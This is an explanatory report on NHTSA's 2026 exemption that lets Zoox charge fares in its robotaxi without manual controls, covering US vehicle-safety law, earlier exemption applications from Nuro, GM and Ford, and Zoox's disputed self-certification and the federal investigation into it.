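# Zoox's 2026 federal exemption to charge fares in a robotaxi with no steering wheel

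## How US law treats a car that has no driver's controls

On July 30, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets and enforces US vehicle safety standards, announced that Zoox, a self-driving company owned by Amazon, may run its robotaxi as a commercial service even though the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA granted Zoox a temporary exemption from parts of eight federal safety standards, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management, the agency approved the exemption on July 29. The official notice (NHTSA, 2026) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on July 31, and the exemption runs from that day through July 31, 2028. Zoox may not sell any of the vehicles to the public, and it also needs state and local approval before it can charge fares.

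Zoox's exemption is the second of its kind for an automated vehicle and the first for one that carries passengers, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Most US driverless taxis have never needed an exemption because they are conventional cars with added sensors and computers.

### The vehicle

Zoox designed its robotaxi for driverless city rides from the start. When the company unveiled it in 2020, Engadget likened it to a single tram carriage. It is 3.63 metres long, steers with all four wheels and travels in either direction, so it has no fixed front or back. Four passengers sit in two rows, facing inward. The top speed is 75 miles per hour, and two battery packs last about 16 hours between charges. Zoox left out the steering wheel, the brake pedal and the mirrors, as Axios noted in *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla,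 too* (2026). For regulatory purposes it is still a passenger car, and Zoox describes it as a sedan in its own paperwork.

An automated driving system replaces the driver. Its hardware and software do all the driving within set conditions. Zoox also employs trained remote assistants who can advise the system or tell it to stop.

The federal ban on noncompliant cars applies to Zoox even though it keeps ownership of its vehicles. In a letter to the agency, *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox said that it owns the whole fleet and handles maintenance, routing and customer support itself. It argued that this control would let it resolve any safety problem quickly and completely. The argument has some merit, because a private owner can ignore a recall notice for years, while a fleet operator has much less excuse to do so.

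### A ban, but no approval beforehand

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, or Safety Act, in 1966 to reduce traffic accidents and the resulting deaths and injuries. The Act directs the Secretary of Transportation to set safety standards, a duty the Secretary has delegated to NHTSA. Its central prohibition, now section 30112 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, bars anyone from manufacturing for sale, selling, offering for sale, importing or introducing into interstate commerce a vehicle that fails any applicable standard.

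The ban on selling noncompliant vehicles also covers introducing them into commerce, and NHTSA reads that phrase broadly enough to include running a fleet, even if the company never sells a car. In the Federal Register notice *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), which invited public comment, the agency described the exemption as permission to "manufacture for sale, sell, or deploy" vehicles that do not fully comply.

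Under the Act, the manufacturer decides which standards apply to its design, determines that the design meets them, and certifies each vehicle as compliant. This process is called self-certification, and the Act does not require NHTSA to approve cars before they reach the road. The agency acts afterwards, when it questions a certification, investigates a defect or seeks a recall.

Zoox and NHTSA disagreed about what the standards required. Zoox had certified its robotaxi as compliant, and in its 2025 letter it still maintained that it had done so in good faith, on a reasonable reading of the standards. According to Zoox, NHTSA's position was that hand and foot controls, windshield wipers and mirrors are required even in a vehicle that only a computer drives. The system did not require the two sides to settle this before Zoox built the vehicles.

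Under self-certification, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA does not ordinarily approve them before they go on the road. The Zoox exemption lifts a prohibition for one company's vehicle, on terms that NHTSA sets, and does not certify the vehicle's quality.

### The missing brake pedal

The Congressional Research Service, in *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process*, describes the federal standards as a minimum threshold for safety. They aim to prevent crashes, protect people during a crash and help them survive its aftermath. Some go beyond requiring results and prescribe particular equipment, such as rearview mirrors and seat belts. A car without a driver's controls has trouble meeting these equipment requirements.

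Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135 requires a pedal for the service brake, the ordinary brake that slows a moving car. Zoox's vehicle has brakes that the driving system applies, but it has no pedal because its designers never meant a human to drive it. It therefore fails the standard, however short its stopping distance. Regulators presumably wanted to ensure that the driver could work the brakes, and had no reason to imagine a car without a driver. The other seven standards in the exemption range from wipers and mirrors to glazing and crash protection.

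Whether a robotaxi needs an exemption doesn't depend on how well its computer drives. One that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can meet every federal standard with nobody in the driver's seat, so it needs no exemption. Sidley points out that this is true of most robotaxis and automated heavy trucks now on US roads. In a passage of the grant notice quoted by Axios, NHTSA acknowledged that it has no performance requirements for a system that replaces the human driver.

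A car with mediocre driving software can meet the federal standards if it has a steering wheel, even one that nobody uses, while a car without a wheel cannot, however good its software is. NHTSA can still treat dangerous software as a safety defect and act against it, which reduces this imbalance in practice. But the agency uses that power after a problem has appeared, whereas the ban on noncompliant equipment applies before the first ride.

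### Two kinds of exemption

The Safety Act contains two powers to lift the ban that matter here, and Zoox has used both.

Section 30114(a) lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for certain purposes, including research and demonstration. The agency historically applied it to vehicles made abroad. From 2016 through 2024, it exempted 347 imported automated vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states. In April 2025, NHTSA announced by letter that it would also accept requests for American-built vehicles for non-commercial research or demonstration. That August, it granted Zoox a demonstration exemption in a letter that set 28 numbered conditions (NHTSA, 2025).

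Section 30113 is the route to a business. Because the detailed rules are in part 555 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lawyers usually speak of a "Part 555 exemption"; "commercial exemption" is a plainer name. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* gives four grounds on which a manufacturer can apply:

- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship, a ground open only to small manufacturers.
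- The exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature.
- It would help to develop or test a low-emission vehicle.
- The vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one, and the standards would otherwise keep it off the market.

Zoox requested its exemption on the ground of overall safety. NHTSA must also find, whatever ground an applicant uses, that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act.

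| | Demonstration exemption | Commercial exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | 49 U.S.C. 30114(a) | 49 U.S.C. 30113 and 49 CFR part 555 |
| Purpose | Research, demonstration and certain other special uses | Temporary production and commercial use |
| Procedure in Zoox's case | A request and a reply by letter | Public notice, a 30-day comment period and a published decision |
| Time from request to answer | June 5 to August 4, 2025 | August 22, 2025 to July 30, 2026 |
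| Vehicles covered | Only those listed in the letter | Up to 2,500 a year, except on the hardship ground |
| Time limit | On operating the vehicles | On making them: two years, or three for hardship |
| Passenger fares | Not allowed, under a condition of the letter | Allowed as far as federal vehicle law is concerned |

The commercial exemption took about eleven months rather than about two, at least partly because applications for one must go through public comment. NHTSA published notice of Zoox's application in March 2026, more than six months after the company filed it and after a round of further questions about the vehicle's design, driving system and operations. The docket received 120 comments.

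The 2025 letter barred Zoox from charging "revenue-generating fares", subscriptions or delivery fees. Section 30114 itself does not expressly forbid commercial activity, as Zoox noted in a footnote to its request. Zoox cited a 1995 letter in which NHTSA had read its authority under the section as having no limits, and a January 2025 proposed rule in which the agency contemplated "some types of commercial operations" that would not undermine the purpose of the exemption. Zoox did not press the argument, and said it would take no revenue from fares during the demonstration. At least for fares, then, NHTSA chose where to draw the line between a demonstration and a business, and a later administration could move it without a new law.

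The two exemptions also expire differently. Zoox's demonstration exemption allowed it to operate the vehicles only until August 4, 2026. Within 15 days of the end of the exemption period, the company would have to prove that it had exported the vehicles, destroyed them or committed to keeping them off public roads. A commercial exemption instead limits when vehicles can be built. Those built within the two-year period can stay in service after it ends, but they remain permanently subject to the terms of the grant.

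Part 555 had appeared to cover only vehicles that a company made after receiving its exemption, which would have excluded the robotaxis Zoox already had. NHTSA changed the regulation when it announced the Zoox decision, and Sidley explains that the amended version can cover vehicles already running under a demonstration exemption. Zoox could therefore move its existing fleet of 105 vehicles into commercial service. The commercial exemption took effect four days before the demonstration exemption was due to end.

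### What the states decide

Neither kind of exemption gives Zoox the right to run a taxi service in any particular city. Federal law governs the vehicle's design, equipment and crash protection, while states govern its use. States license drivers, register cars, write traffic law and decide, sometimes with local authorities, who may carry passengers for money.

Section 30103 of the Safety Act, headed "Relationship to other laws" in the U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2010), sets the boundary between federal and state authority. Where a federal standard is in force, a state generally may not impose a different standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. Nevada cannot write its own brake standard for passenger cars, for example, but it can refuse a permit to a company that wants to carry paying passengers in them.

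This split worked while people did the driving, with states examining the driver and the federal government regulating the vehicle. An automated driving system is part of the vehicle and does the driver's job, so it belongs to both categories. Because there is no federal standard for such systems, states have been able to set their own conditions for driverless operation. NHTSA complained of a "patchwork regulatory landscape" in its press release announcing the Zoox decision, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, and said it wanted a single national standard.

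An exemption also lets NHTSA regulate driving, because the agency can attach conditions on how the vehicle operates. The 2025 letter confined Zoox's vehicles to roads with posted limits of no more than 25 miles per hour in San Francisco, 40 in Foster City, California, and 45 in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. It prohibited operation in heavy rain, heavy fog or winds above 25 miles per hour. It also required an attentive remote assistant to be on duty at all times, ready to make any vehicle stop or pull over. A robotaxi that meets every safety standard faces no such conditions because it needs no exemption. Because Zoox left out the pedals, its driving came under closer federal supervision than that of companies whose software does much the same work in conventional cars.

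In addition to those federal conditions, the letter required Zoox to obey all state and local law and to hold any permits its routes required. The commercial exemption leaves those requirements in place. Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025. On the day of the announcement, Funk (2026) reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* that Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge for them.

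## Earlier applications for the same exemption: Nuro, General Motors and Ford

Before Zoox, NHTSA had granted a commercial exemption for only one automated vehicle, a small delivery pod from the robotics company Nuro. General Motors had applied twice and Ford once, for vehicles much more like Zoox's, but NHTSA never ruled on any of the three applications.

### Nuro's delivery vehicle

Nuro applied in October 2018 and received its exemption on February 11, 2020, a little under 16 months later. Its vehicle, the R2X, was electric, had a top speed of 25 miles per hour and was lower and narrower than an ordinary car. It had no seats, steering wheel or pedals. Nuro planned to keep the vehicles and use them to deliver goods for grocery stores and other merchants.

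The R2X's low top speed made it a low-speed vehicle under federal rules, a class for four-wheeled vehicles with a top speed between 20 and 25 miles per hour and a maximum loaded weight under 3,000 pounds. NHTSA created the class in 1998, after people had begun to drive electric vehicles the size of golf carts on public roads. When Nuro applied, a low-speed vehicle had to meet only one federal safety standard, rather than the long list that applies to passenger cars. That standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 500, requires lamps, mirrors, a windshield, a parking brake and a backup camera, among other things.

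The federal safety standard for low-speed vehicles does not require a steering wheel or a brake pedal. According to NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020), a manufacturer could already legally build a low-speed vehicle without manual controls. Nuro had apparently done so with an earlier model, the R1, which had made deliveries in Arizona. So Nuro's vehicle, the only automated vehicle to get a commercial exemption before Zoox's, did not need an exemption for its lack of manual controls.

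Nuro needed an exemption from three smaller requirements. Standard No. 500 requires mirrors, but the R2X's driving system used cameras and other sensors to monitor the road, and NHTSA noted that protruding side mirrors could be a hazard to other road users. The standard also requires a windshield of approved glazing to protect the people inside and give the driver a clear view, but the R2X carried no driver or passengers. The third requirement limits how long the backup camera's picture may stay on after the vehicle leaves reverse, so that it does not distract the driver. NHTSA waived all three, along with parts of the camera tests that were impossible on a vehicle of this design. Elaine Chao, then Secretary of Transportation, said in NHTSA's announcement that features such as mirrors and windshields "no longer make sense" on such a vehicle.

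To judge safety, NHTSA compared the R2X with a hypothetical version that had the mirrors, the windshield and a compliant camera. Both versions would use the same driving software, so its quality did not affect the comparison. Several advocacy groups objected that Nuro had disclosed too little about how well the system drove. NHTSA replied that the law required the exempted vehicle only to be as safe as the compliant one, not to meet an absolute standard of safety. It added that the competence of the driving system might become relevant if a company sought exemption from many more requirements than Nuro had.

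NHTSA dealt with the driving through conditions instead. It allowed Nuro to build up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, or 5,000 over the two-year exemption, on terms that would bind each vehicle for its whole working life:

- Nuro had to report a crash within 24 hours and send detailed data within a further seven days, including what the driving system had detected and done in the 30 seconds beforehand.
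- Every 90 days it had to report miles driven, changes to the software, traffic violations and every occasion on which a remote operator took over.
- It had to be able to order the whole fleet to stop, and to halt operations after any cybersecurity incident that might affect safety until NHTSA let it resume.
- It had to keep ownership and control of the vehicles, and obey state and local law.

Nuro and a carmakers' trade group wanted much narrower reporting requirements. NHTSA refused, partly because it wanted the information for future rules. It did not tell Nuro which roads to use or what weather to avoid, although it later did so for Zoox's demonstration fleet. Perhaps it left those decisions to Nuro and the states because Nuro's vehicle carried no people and was limited to 25 miles per hour.

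### General Motors tries twice

General Motors had applied in January 2018, nine months before Nuro, to exempt a version of its electric Chevrolet Bolt without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA did not ask for public comment until March 2019, when it published *General Motors, LLC—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2019). It still had not decided in October 2020, when Cruise, GM's majority-owned self-driving company, announced that the application would be withdrawn. The Star's *Cruise, GM to seek US okay for self-driving vehicle* (2020) explains that the companies now wanted an exemption for a different vehicle, the Cruise Origin.

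The Origin was the closest predecessor of Zoox's robotaxi. It had subway-style doors, seats that faced each other and no human controls. Cruise announced the new application in February 2022 in *Seeking NHTSA review of the Origin* and said the vehicle did not need a steering wheel or a sun visor to operate safely. According to NHTSA's summary, GM asked for exemption from parts of six standards and for permission to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

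The evidence about driverless cars was changing while NHTSA considered the application, which it published in July 2022. That August it extended the comment period after five requests for more time. GM and Cruise filed comments in September 2022, as did San Francisco, where Cruise was testing its cars. GM and Cruise filed further answers in March 2023, and San Francisco added to its comments that August. In the additional comments, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) said it knew of no state or federal agency that collected data on the new hazards driverless cars created, and urged NHTSA to make collecting it a condition of any approval. The city had already renamed one group of problems from "travel lane failures" to "street interference incidents", and was still sorting them into categories.

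In July 2023 NHTSA's acting administrator, Ann Carlson, promised a decision on GM's request "in the coming weeks", according to Reuters' *US to decide on GM request to deploy self-driving cars* (2023). That October one of Cruise's self-driving Bolts was involved in an accident in San Francisco. When GM put the Origin on hold indefinitely in July 2024, nearly two and a half years after filing the request, NHTSA still had not acted on it (Carrier Management, 2024).

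GM said it wanted to concentrate its resources on a next-generation Bolt. Fortune's *GM-owned Cruise has lost interest in cars without steering wheels* (2024) put the decision in the context of the accident and the long wait for regulators that every company with a pedal-less car faced. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said there might be an opportunity for a vehicle like the Origin in the future. But by December 2024 GM had stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis and was turning the company towards driver-assistance systems, Michigan Public (2024) reported. The delay can't have helped the Origin, but an exemption in 2023 probably wouldn't have saved it, because Cruise would still have had the accident and GM would still have faced the cost of funding Cruise.

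### Ford gives up its application

Ford applied on July 28, 2021, for exemption from parts of seven standards. It wanted to deploy up to 2,500 self-driving vehicles a year without the human controls that the rules required. NHTSA published the application almost a year later, on July 21, 2022. It published GM's the same day, although GM had filed about seven months after Ford.

Ford withdrew its petition on February 13, 2023, and NHTSA's *Ford Motor Company* (2023) closed the matter without a ruling. Ford had decided to shut down Argo AI, its self-driving venture, according to Reuters' *Ford withdraws petition seeking U.S. approval to deploy self-driving vehicles* (2023), and no longer had a business that could use the exemption.

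### Why NHTSA took so long

NHTSA has since conceded that its usual approach was "inadequate" for deciding such applications promptly. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) gives two reasons.

One problem was that NHTSA wrote a single, fixed set of conditions for the whole life of a vehicle, which doesn't suit a car whose software keeps changing. A service may begin at low speed in one small area and later expand to do entirely different things, so the agency had to write conditions in advance for abilities the vehicle did not yet have. It now puts the detailed limits in an operational authorization, a separate document that it can revise.

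The other reason was that applications for automated vehicles usually left out information NHTSA wanted, and each round of follow-up questions took time. The agency's interim guidance now lists what companies should send at the start.

HOLON, a company based in Germany, has also applied for an exemption, to deploy an automated bus for 15 passengers, nine of them seated. The bus has no steering wheel or pedals, only a limited manual mode for emergencies at about 3.7 miles per hour. NHTSA's *HOLON U.S. Inc.-Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2024) opened the request, which covers parts of seven standards, for public comment in November 2024, after HOLON had answered one set of questions. The comment period closed in January 2025, NHTSA asked a second set, and HOLON's answers arrived in July. NHTSA's *HOLON* (2025) reopened the comment period in September, 13 months after HOLON had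 submitted its final application, so that the public could see the complete file.

NHTSA's account is believable, but it explains some delays better than others. The agency can publish an application and invite comments before settling any conditions, yet this first step took about 14 months for GM's Bolt and nearly 12 for Ford. Fixed conditions can hardly explain that wait, though follow-up questions may. Nuro's case also shows that NHTSA could write lifelong conditions for a slow vehicle that carried no people.

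Zoox's timetable suggests that the new approach shortened the wait between publication and decision. NHTSA took longer to publish Zoox's application than it had taken to publish GM's for the Origin, but it then decided within about five months. The Origin application had been public for two years without a decision when GM shelved the vehicle. One quick decision is weak evidence, though, especially from an administration that had made faster exemptions a policy goal.

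On July 30, 2026, NHTSA disclosed that it was reviewing a request from another company, Robomart, for exemption from certain requirements of Standard No. 500. The request covers a low-speed vehicle that a computer operates with no human driver on board. Carscoops (2026) describes it as a delivery vehicle. NHTSA said it would seek public comment after finishing its initial evaluation. Legally, Robomart's request resembles Nuro's more than Zoox's.

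| Applicant | Vehicle | Applied | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | Car based on the Chevrolet Bolt, without steering wheel or pedals | January 2018 | A limited number of vehicles | GM announced its withdrawal in October 2020 |
| Nuro | R2X low-speed delivery vehicle, no occupants | October 23, 2018 | Three requirements of Standard No. 500 | Granted February 11, 2020, for two years and up to 2,500 vehicles per 12 months |
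| Ford | Self-driving vehicle without the required human controls | July 28, 2021 | Parts of seven standards; up to 2,500 vehicles a year | Ford withdrew on February 13, 2023 |
| General Motors | Cruise Origin | February 2022 | Parts of six standards; up to 2,500 vehicles a year | No decision by July 2024, when GM shelved the vehicle |
| HOLON | Automated bus for 15 passengers | August 28, 2024 | Parts of seven standards; up to 2,500 vehicles a year | Comment period reopened in September 2025; no exemption before Zoox's |
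| Zoox | Robotaxi for four passengers | August 22, 2025 | Parts of eight standards | Grant announced July 30, 2026, for two years and up to 2,500 vehicles a year |
| Robomart | Low-speed delivery vehicle | By July 2026 | Certain requirements of Standard No. 500 | Under initial review on July 30, 2026 |

### In what sense Zoox is first

Zoox's exemption is the first commercial one for a passenger-carrying vehicle with an automated driving system. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, describes it more narrowly as the first for such a vehicle without manually operated driving controls.

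Broader claims that Zoox was first can easily be wrong. Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* reports Zoox's statement that no purpose-built autonomous vehicle of this kind had previously received an exemption for commercial deployment. That is true only if "this kind" means a vehicle for passengers, because Nuro also designed the R2X to drive itself and NHTSA exempted it for commercial use. Nor was Zoox the first company to receive an exemption for any noncompliant automated vehicle, since NHTSA had already exempted hundreds of imported ones for research and demonstration.

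NHTSA could waive the windshield requirement for Nuro because its vehicle carried no people. Zoox's vehicle carries passengers, so the agency also had to decide whether to exempt it from standards that protect people inside a car during a crash. Zoox's exemption covers two of those standards.

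## From self-certification in 2022 to free demonstration rides in 2025

On June 30, 2022, Zoox attached a label to a robotaxi certifying that the vehicle met every applicable federal safety standard. Nuro, General Motors and Ford, by contrast, began by asking for exemptions. In July 2022, Mark Rosekind, Zoox's chief safety innovation officer, called the certification a "historic milestone in the autonomous vehicle industry", according to Carscoops' *Amazon’s Zoox Faces Inquiry Over Autonomous Vehicle Certification For Public Roads*.

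That spring, Zoox had told NHTSA that it planned to self-certify the vehicle, although it did not need the agency's agreement. But the Safety Act requires the vehicle to comply with the standards and separately requires the manufacturer to take reasonable care in certifying that it does. A company that certifies in good faith but is wrong must still recall the vehicle.

### What NHTSA had already decided about pedals

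NHTSA had changed its position once on cars without manual controls. Google had asked about a design with no steering wheel or brake pedal, and in 2016 NHTSA told it that a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle unless the agency could verify its compliance using its own test procedures. Standard No. 126, for example, requires electronic stability control, which applies the brakes automatically to prevent a loss of control. NHTSA tests it with a machine that turns the steering wheel in a set pattern, so a car without a steering wheel can't take the test, however stable it is.

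NHTSA (2020) withdrew this part of the Google letter in a notice of interpretation that December. The agency now said that the test procedures show manufacturers how it will test a car, but are not requirements. A manufacturer could certify a car using simulation, engineering analysis or a different test, provided it took reasonable care.

This helped companies like Zoox, but a vehicle must still have any equipment that a standard requires, rather than merely mentions in a test. NHTSA gave the example of the brake pedal. Standard No. 135 requires a foot control for the service brakes, and NHTSA wrote that a manufacturer who wanted to leave it out "must seek an exemption" until the agency changed the rule.

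A year and a half before Zoox certified its robotaxi, NHTSA had declared that nobody could certify a car without a brake pedal. Zoox knew this, because it had disagreed in a public comment in January 2021. In March 2022, when NHTSA adapted its crash-protection standards to vehicles without manual controls, it warned again in a footnote that other standards would probably have to change too before a company could build a computer-driven vehicle for sale without an exemption.

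### Questions under oath

On September 6, 2022, NHTSA sent Zoox a formal demand for information. The *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc* contained 20 numbered requests, which the company had to answer under oath by November 7. Failing to answer fully or truthfully could cost it up to $24,423 a day.

Several of NHTSA's questions show how poorly the standards fit the vehicle. Federal rules define a driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control system, and NHTSA asked whether the robotaxi had a driver and, if so, who or what it was. Either answer would have caused Zoox some difficulty, because software is not an occupant, and a vehicle without a driver can hardly meet a rule that the driver must be able to reach certain controls. NHTSA also asked how Zoox had decided which end was the front, since the vehicle runs in both directions, and whether turning the steering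 wheel cancelled the turn signals.

Zoox had classified the robotaxi as a passenger car for its certification, but it had also said on Twitter that cars need windshield wipers to see in the rain and that "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue." NHTSA quoted the remark to the company alongside the sentence in Standard No. 104 that requires a power-driven wiping system on "each vehicle".

In its last requests, NHTSA raised the central issues in the dispute, asking how a vehicle with no apparent brake pedal could comply with Standard No. 135 and how Zoox had managed without a commercial exemption.

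### Zoox's legal argument

Zoox (2022) answered on November 7 in a 29-page letter, much of which described ordinary testing. The company used NHTSA's published procedures as written for twenty standards and with minor adjustments for another four. For three more, it devised its own way of applying the controls and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. Many of the laboratories it hired also do NHTSA's testing. All of this was close to what the agency had allowed in 2020.

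The harder cases were rules that seem to require particular equipment, and for these Zoox argued from the rules' purpose. The Safety Act defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for performance. Zoox took this to mean that a standard should set a result and leave the design to the manufacturer. To interpret each of these rules, the company looked at why NHTSA had written it, what danger it addressed and how the agency had treated new technology in the past.

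Zoox had precedents for this. Standard No. 102 did not allow an engine to start with the shift lever in a drive position, which, read literally, banned hybrid cars that switch their engines off at a stop and start them again. In 1999 NHTSA read the rule as applying only when the driver operates the starter, and promised to update the wording. In a 2016 letter on a question closer to Zoox's own problem, NHTSA accepted that a vehicle could apply the service brake itself, without a driver's foot, even though Standard No. 114 refers to the brake being "depressed".

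Both precedents support reading old rules flexibly, but in each case a manufacturer had described its design and NHTSA had replied that the rule allowed it. NHTSA had already rejected such a reading for the brake pedal. The wording was also against Zoox, because "depressed" leaves open who or what does the pressing, while a requirement for a foot control is hard to meet without one. The company's position may have been stronger on other equipment, such as wipers and mirrors, which the 2020 notice did not address by name.

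The public version of the letter omits most of the detailed answers, so the argument is difficult to judge standard by standard. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2022), Zoox asked NHTSA to keep those answers secret indefinitely, arguing that competitors would otherwise learn about its technology and its methods of checking compliance. Such requests are common, but the withheld answers include Zoox's explanation of how a car without a brake pedal complied with a rule that requires one.

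Zoox still stood by its argument when it applied for an exemption in 2025. It added that NHTSA itself had accepted that a driver's seat and at least some manual controls were unnecessary. Zoox said this made the remaining requirements ambiguous, and that the agency could have resolved the ambiguity with a new interpretation. NHTSA maintained that the controls and visibility aids were required and that only an exemption would suffice.

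### Investigation AQ23001

Meanwhile, Zoox had started using the vehicle. On February 11, 2023, it carried employees on public roads in Foster City, California, where the company is based. According to InsideEVs' *Feds Reviewing Self-Certified Zoox Robotaxi After Public Road Debut*, Zoox obtained its state permit by certifying that the robotaxi met the federal standards.

NHTSA opened a formal investigation, Audit Query AQ23001, on March 3, 2023, the date given in its official opening summary, the *ODI Resume* (2023). The summary's electronic signature is from Monday, March 6, which explains why Shepardson, writing for Reuters, reported that the agency had announced the probe that day. A later Reuters story in Carrier Management put the start in 2022. That date probably refers to the Special Order, with which NHTSA began asking questions before it opened the investigation.

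NHTSA wanted to know how far the certification rested on "unilaterally developed test procedures" or on decisions that certain standards did not apply to such an unusual vehicle. The test procedures were less of a risk for Zoox, because the 2020 notice let manufacturers use their own tests. But NHTSA had also written in that notice that it was not making any standard inapplicable to automated vehicles.

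In 2024 three NHTSA employees inspected two vehicles at a Zoox facility in Las Vegas, using calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. In December the agency sent Zoox a report listing "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. The agency did not publish the report, but The Washington Post obtained it through public records requests to state regulators. The Post's account, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025), is the main public source for what the inspectors found.

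Most of the findings that the newspaper described were visible without measurement. The inspectors noted that the car had no brake pedal, mirrors, wipers or defogger. They did not count the missing steering wheel as a violation, because of the changes NHTSA had made in 2022.

They also found that the windshields were not made of the required type of glass. A computer doesn't need a rearview mirror, but the type of glass may well matter to passengers in a crash. Michael Brooks, executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, called it "a big screwup on their part" and wondered what crash tests might reveal. Zoox said its recent discussions with NHTSA concerned mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a brake pedal, equipment that made sense only for human drivers, but it did not mention the glass.

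Experts disagreed about how much the report mattered. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, said it did not show that the vehicle was inherently unsafe, and had no bearing on how well the software drove. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, was more concerned with the company's conduct and described its strategy as "get on the road and ask forgiveness later".

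Koopman's criticism is largely fair, because NHTSA had been so clear about the pedal. Still, Zoox did not hide what it was doing, and GM's fruitless wait over the Bolt had shown that the lawful alternative was unattractive. A company in a hurry to put such a car on the road had an obvious reason to try certification first.

The findings also threatened Zoox's position in California, where state rules require automated vehicles to meet the federal standards. Wansley said he did not see how the state could let Zoox keep testing without a federal exemption. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said only that it knew of the ongoing federal review. Nevada's motor vehicle department had taken no action.

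Under NHTSA's usual procedure, a manufacturer may try to rebut an apparent noncompliance, and the agency pursues a recall if the rebuttal fails. Here, a recall would probably have meant taking the vehicles off the road. Zoox could perhaps have replaced the glass, but a brake pedal would have been useless in a car with no driver's seat. In March 2025 NHTSA said it was still talking to the company and "considering all options".

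### Demonstration exemptions for American-built vehicles

On April 24, 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a set of policies for automated vehicles, one of which opened NHTSA's demonstration exemptions to vehicles built in the United States. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework* (2025) presents the policies as part of a race with China.

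Until then, a company could apply for a demonstration exemption for a noncompliant prototype it had built abroad and imported, but not for the same prototype built in California. The restriction came from NHTSA's regulations, which cover only imports, and not from the Safety Act. Section 30114(a) of the Act does not mention where a vehicle comes from. NHTSA had applied that section to imports because of the circumstances in which Congress first wrote it.

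NHTSA reasoned that the section was "self-executing", so it could decide requests one at a time while it worked on permanent procedures. This reading fits the text of the law well enough. It also allowed NHTSA to decide the first American cases by letter, without publishing rules for domestic applicants or asking the public for comment.

Zoox was the first company to benefit. The change came at a good time for Zoox, four months after the inspection report, but nothing on the public record shows that NHTSA made it to help the company. In January, an industry group that represents Zoox had asked for a reinterpretation of the standards that would have allowed cars without traditional controls. NHTSA instead kept its interpretation of the standards and made it easier to get exemptions from them.

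Zoox applied on June 5, 2025, telling NHTSA that it was doing so "in order to resolve this matter". It proposed to carry invited riders in Foster City, San Francisco and Clark County, Nevada, and eventually in Austin and Miami, for at least 52 weeks. It expected to keep its existing robotaxis on the road while NHTSA considered the request, and it expected a grant to fully resolve the concerns behind the investigation.

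### The letter of August 4, 2025

NHTSA granted the request on August 4, and U.S. Department of Transportation's *NHTSA Issues First-Ever Demonstration Exemption to American-Built Automated Vehicles* (2025) carries the announcement, dated August 6. The permission covered Foster City, San Francisco and Clark County, but not Austin or Miami. These are the most important of the 28 conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
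|---|---|
| 1 | Only the vehicles listed in an appendix may operate. Any others need separate permission, even if they are the same model. |
| 2 | Zoox may not sell or transfer the vehicles, or carry passengers for revenue-generating fares. |
| 3 | Vehicles must stay on approved roads with posted limits of no more than 40 mph in Foster City, 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph in Clark County. |
| 6 | Staff may drive a vehicle remotely only to recover or reposition it, or for other short field operations. |
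| 7 | A trained, attentive remote assistant must be on duty, ready to make each vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over. |
| 9 | No more than 50 vehicles may operate at once until Zoox has reported on a full month of operation and met with NHTSA. |
| 13 | No operation in heavy rain, snow, hail, heavy fog or smoke, in winds above 25 mph, or on flooded or icy roads. |
| 14 | Zoox needs permission for any change in how, where or under what conditions the vehicles operate, and should allow NHTSA 45 days to answer. |
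| 16 | Labels inside and outside must warn people that the vehicle is exempt from federal standards. Zoox must cover or remove any claim that it complies. |
| 18 | Zoox must report crashes and injuries within one business day, and certain other incidents within five. |
| 20 and 21 | Zoox must report on specified events and each vehicle's mileage by the 15th of every month. |
| 25 | No passengers under 8, and none under 18 without an adult. |
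| 26 | Zoox must prove within 15 days of the end of the exemption that it has exported or destroyed the vehicles, or will keep them off public roads. |

The limit of 50 vehicles applied during a trial period. To end it, Zoox had to submit its August figures, attend a meeting with NHTSA and "reasonably" consider what the agency said there. The condition did not require the fleet to meet a crash rate or any other performance target.

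The reporting rules were stricter than Nuro's, which had required a regular report every 90 days, and they covered more than crashes. Condition 18 required Zoox to tell NHTSA about traffic citations, unexpected lane departures and any vehicle that sat in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. San Francisco had complained in the Cruise case that nobody collected information about new hazards of this kind, but NHTSA now collected it, at least for Zoox's vehicles.

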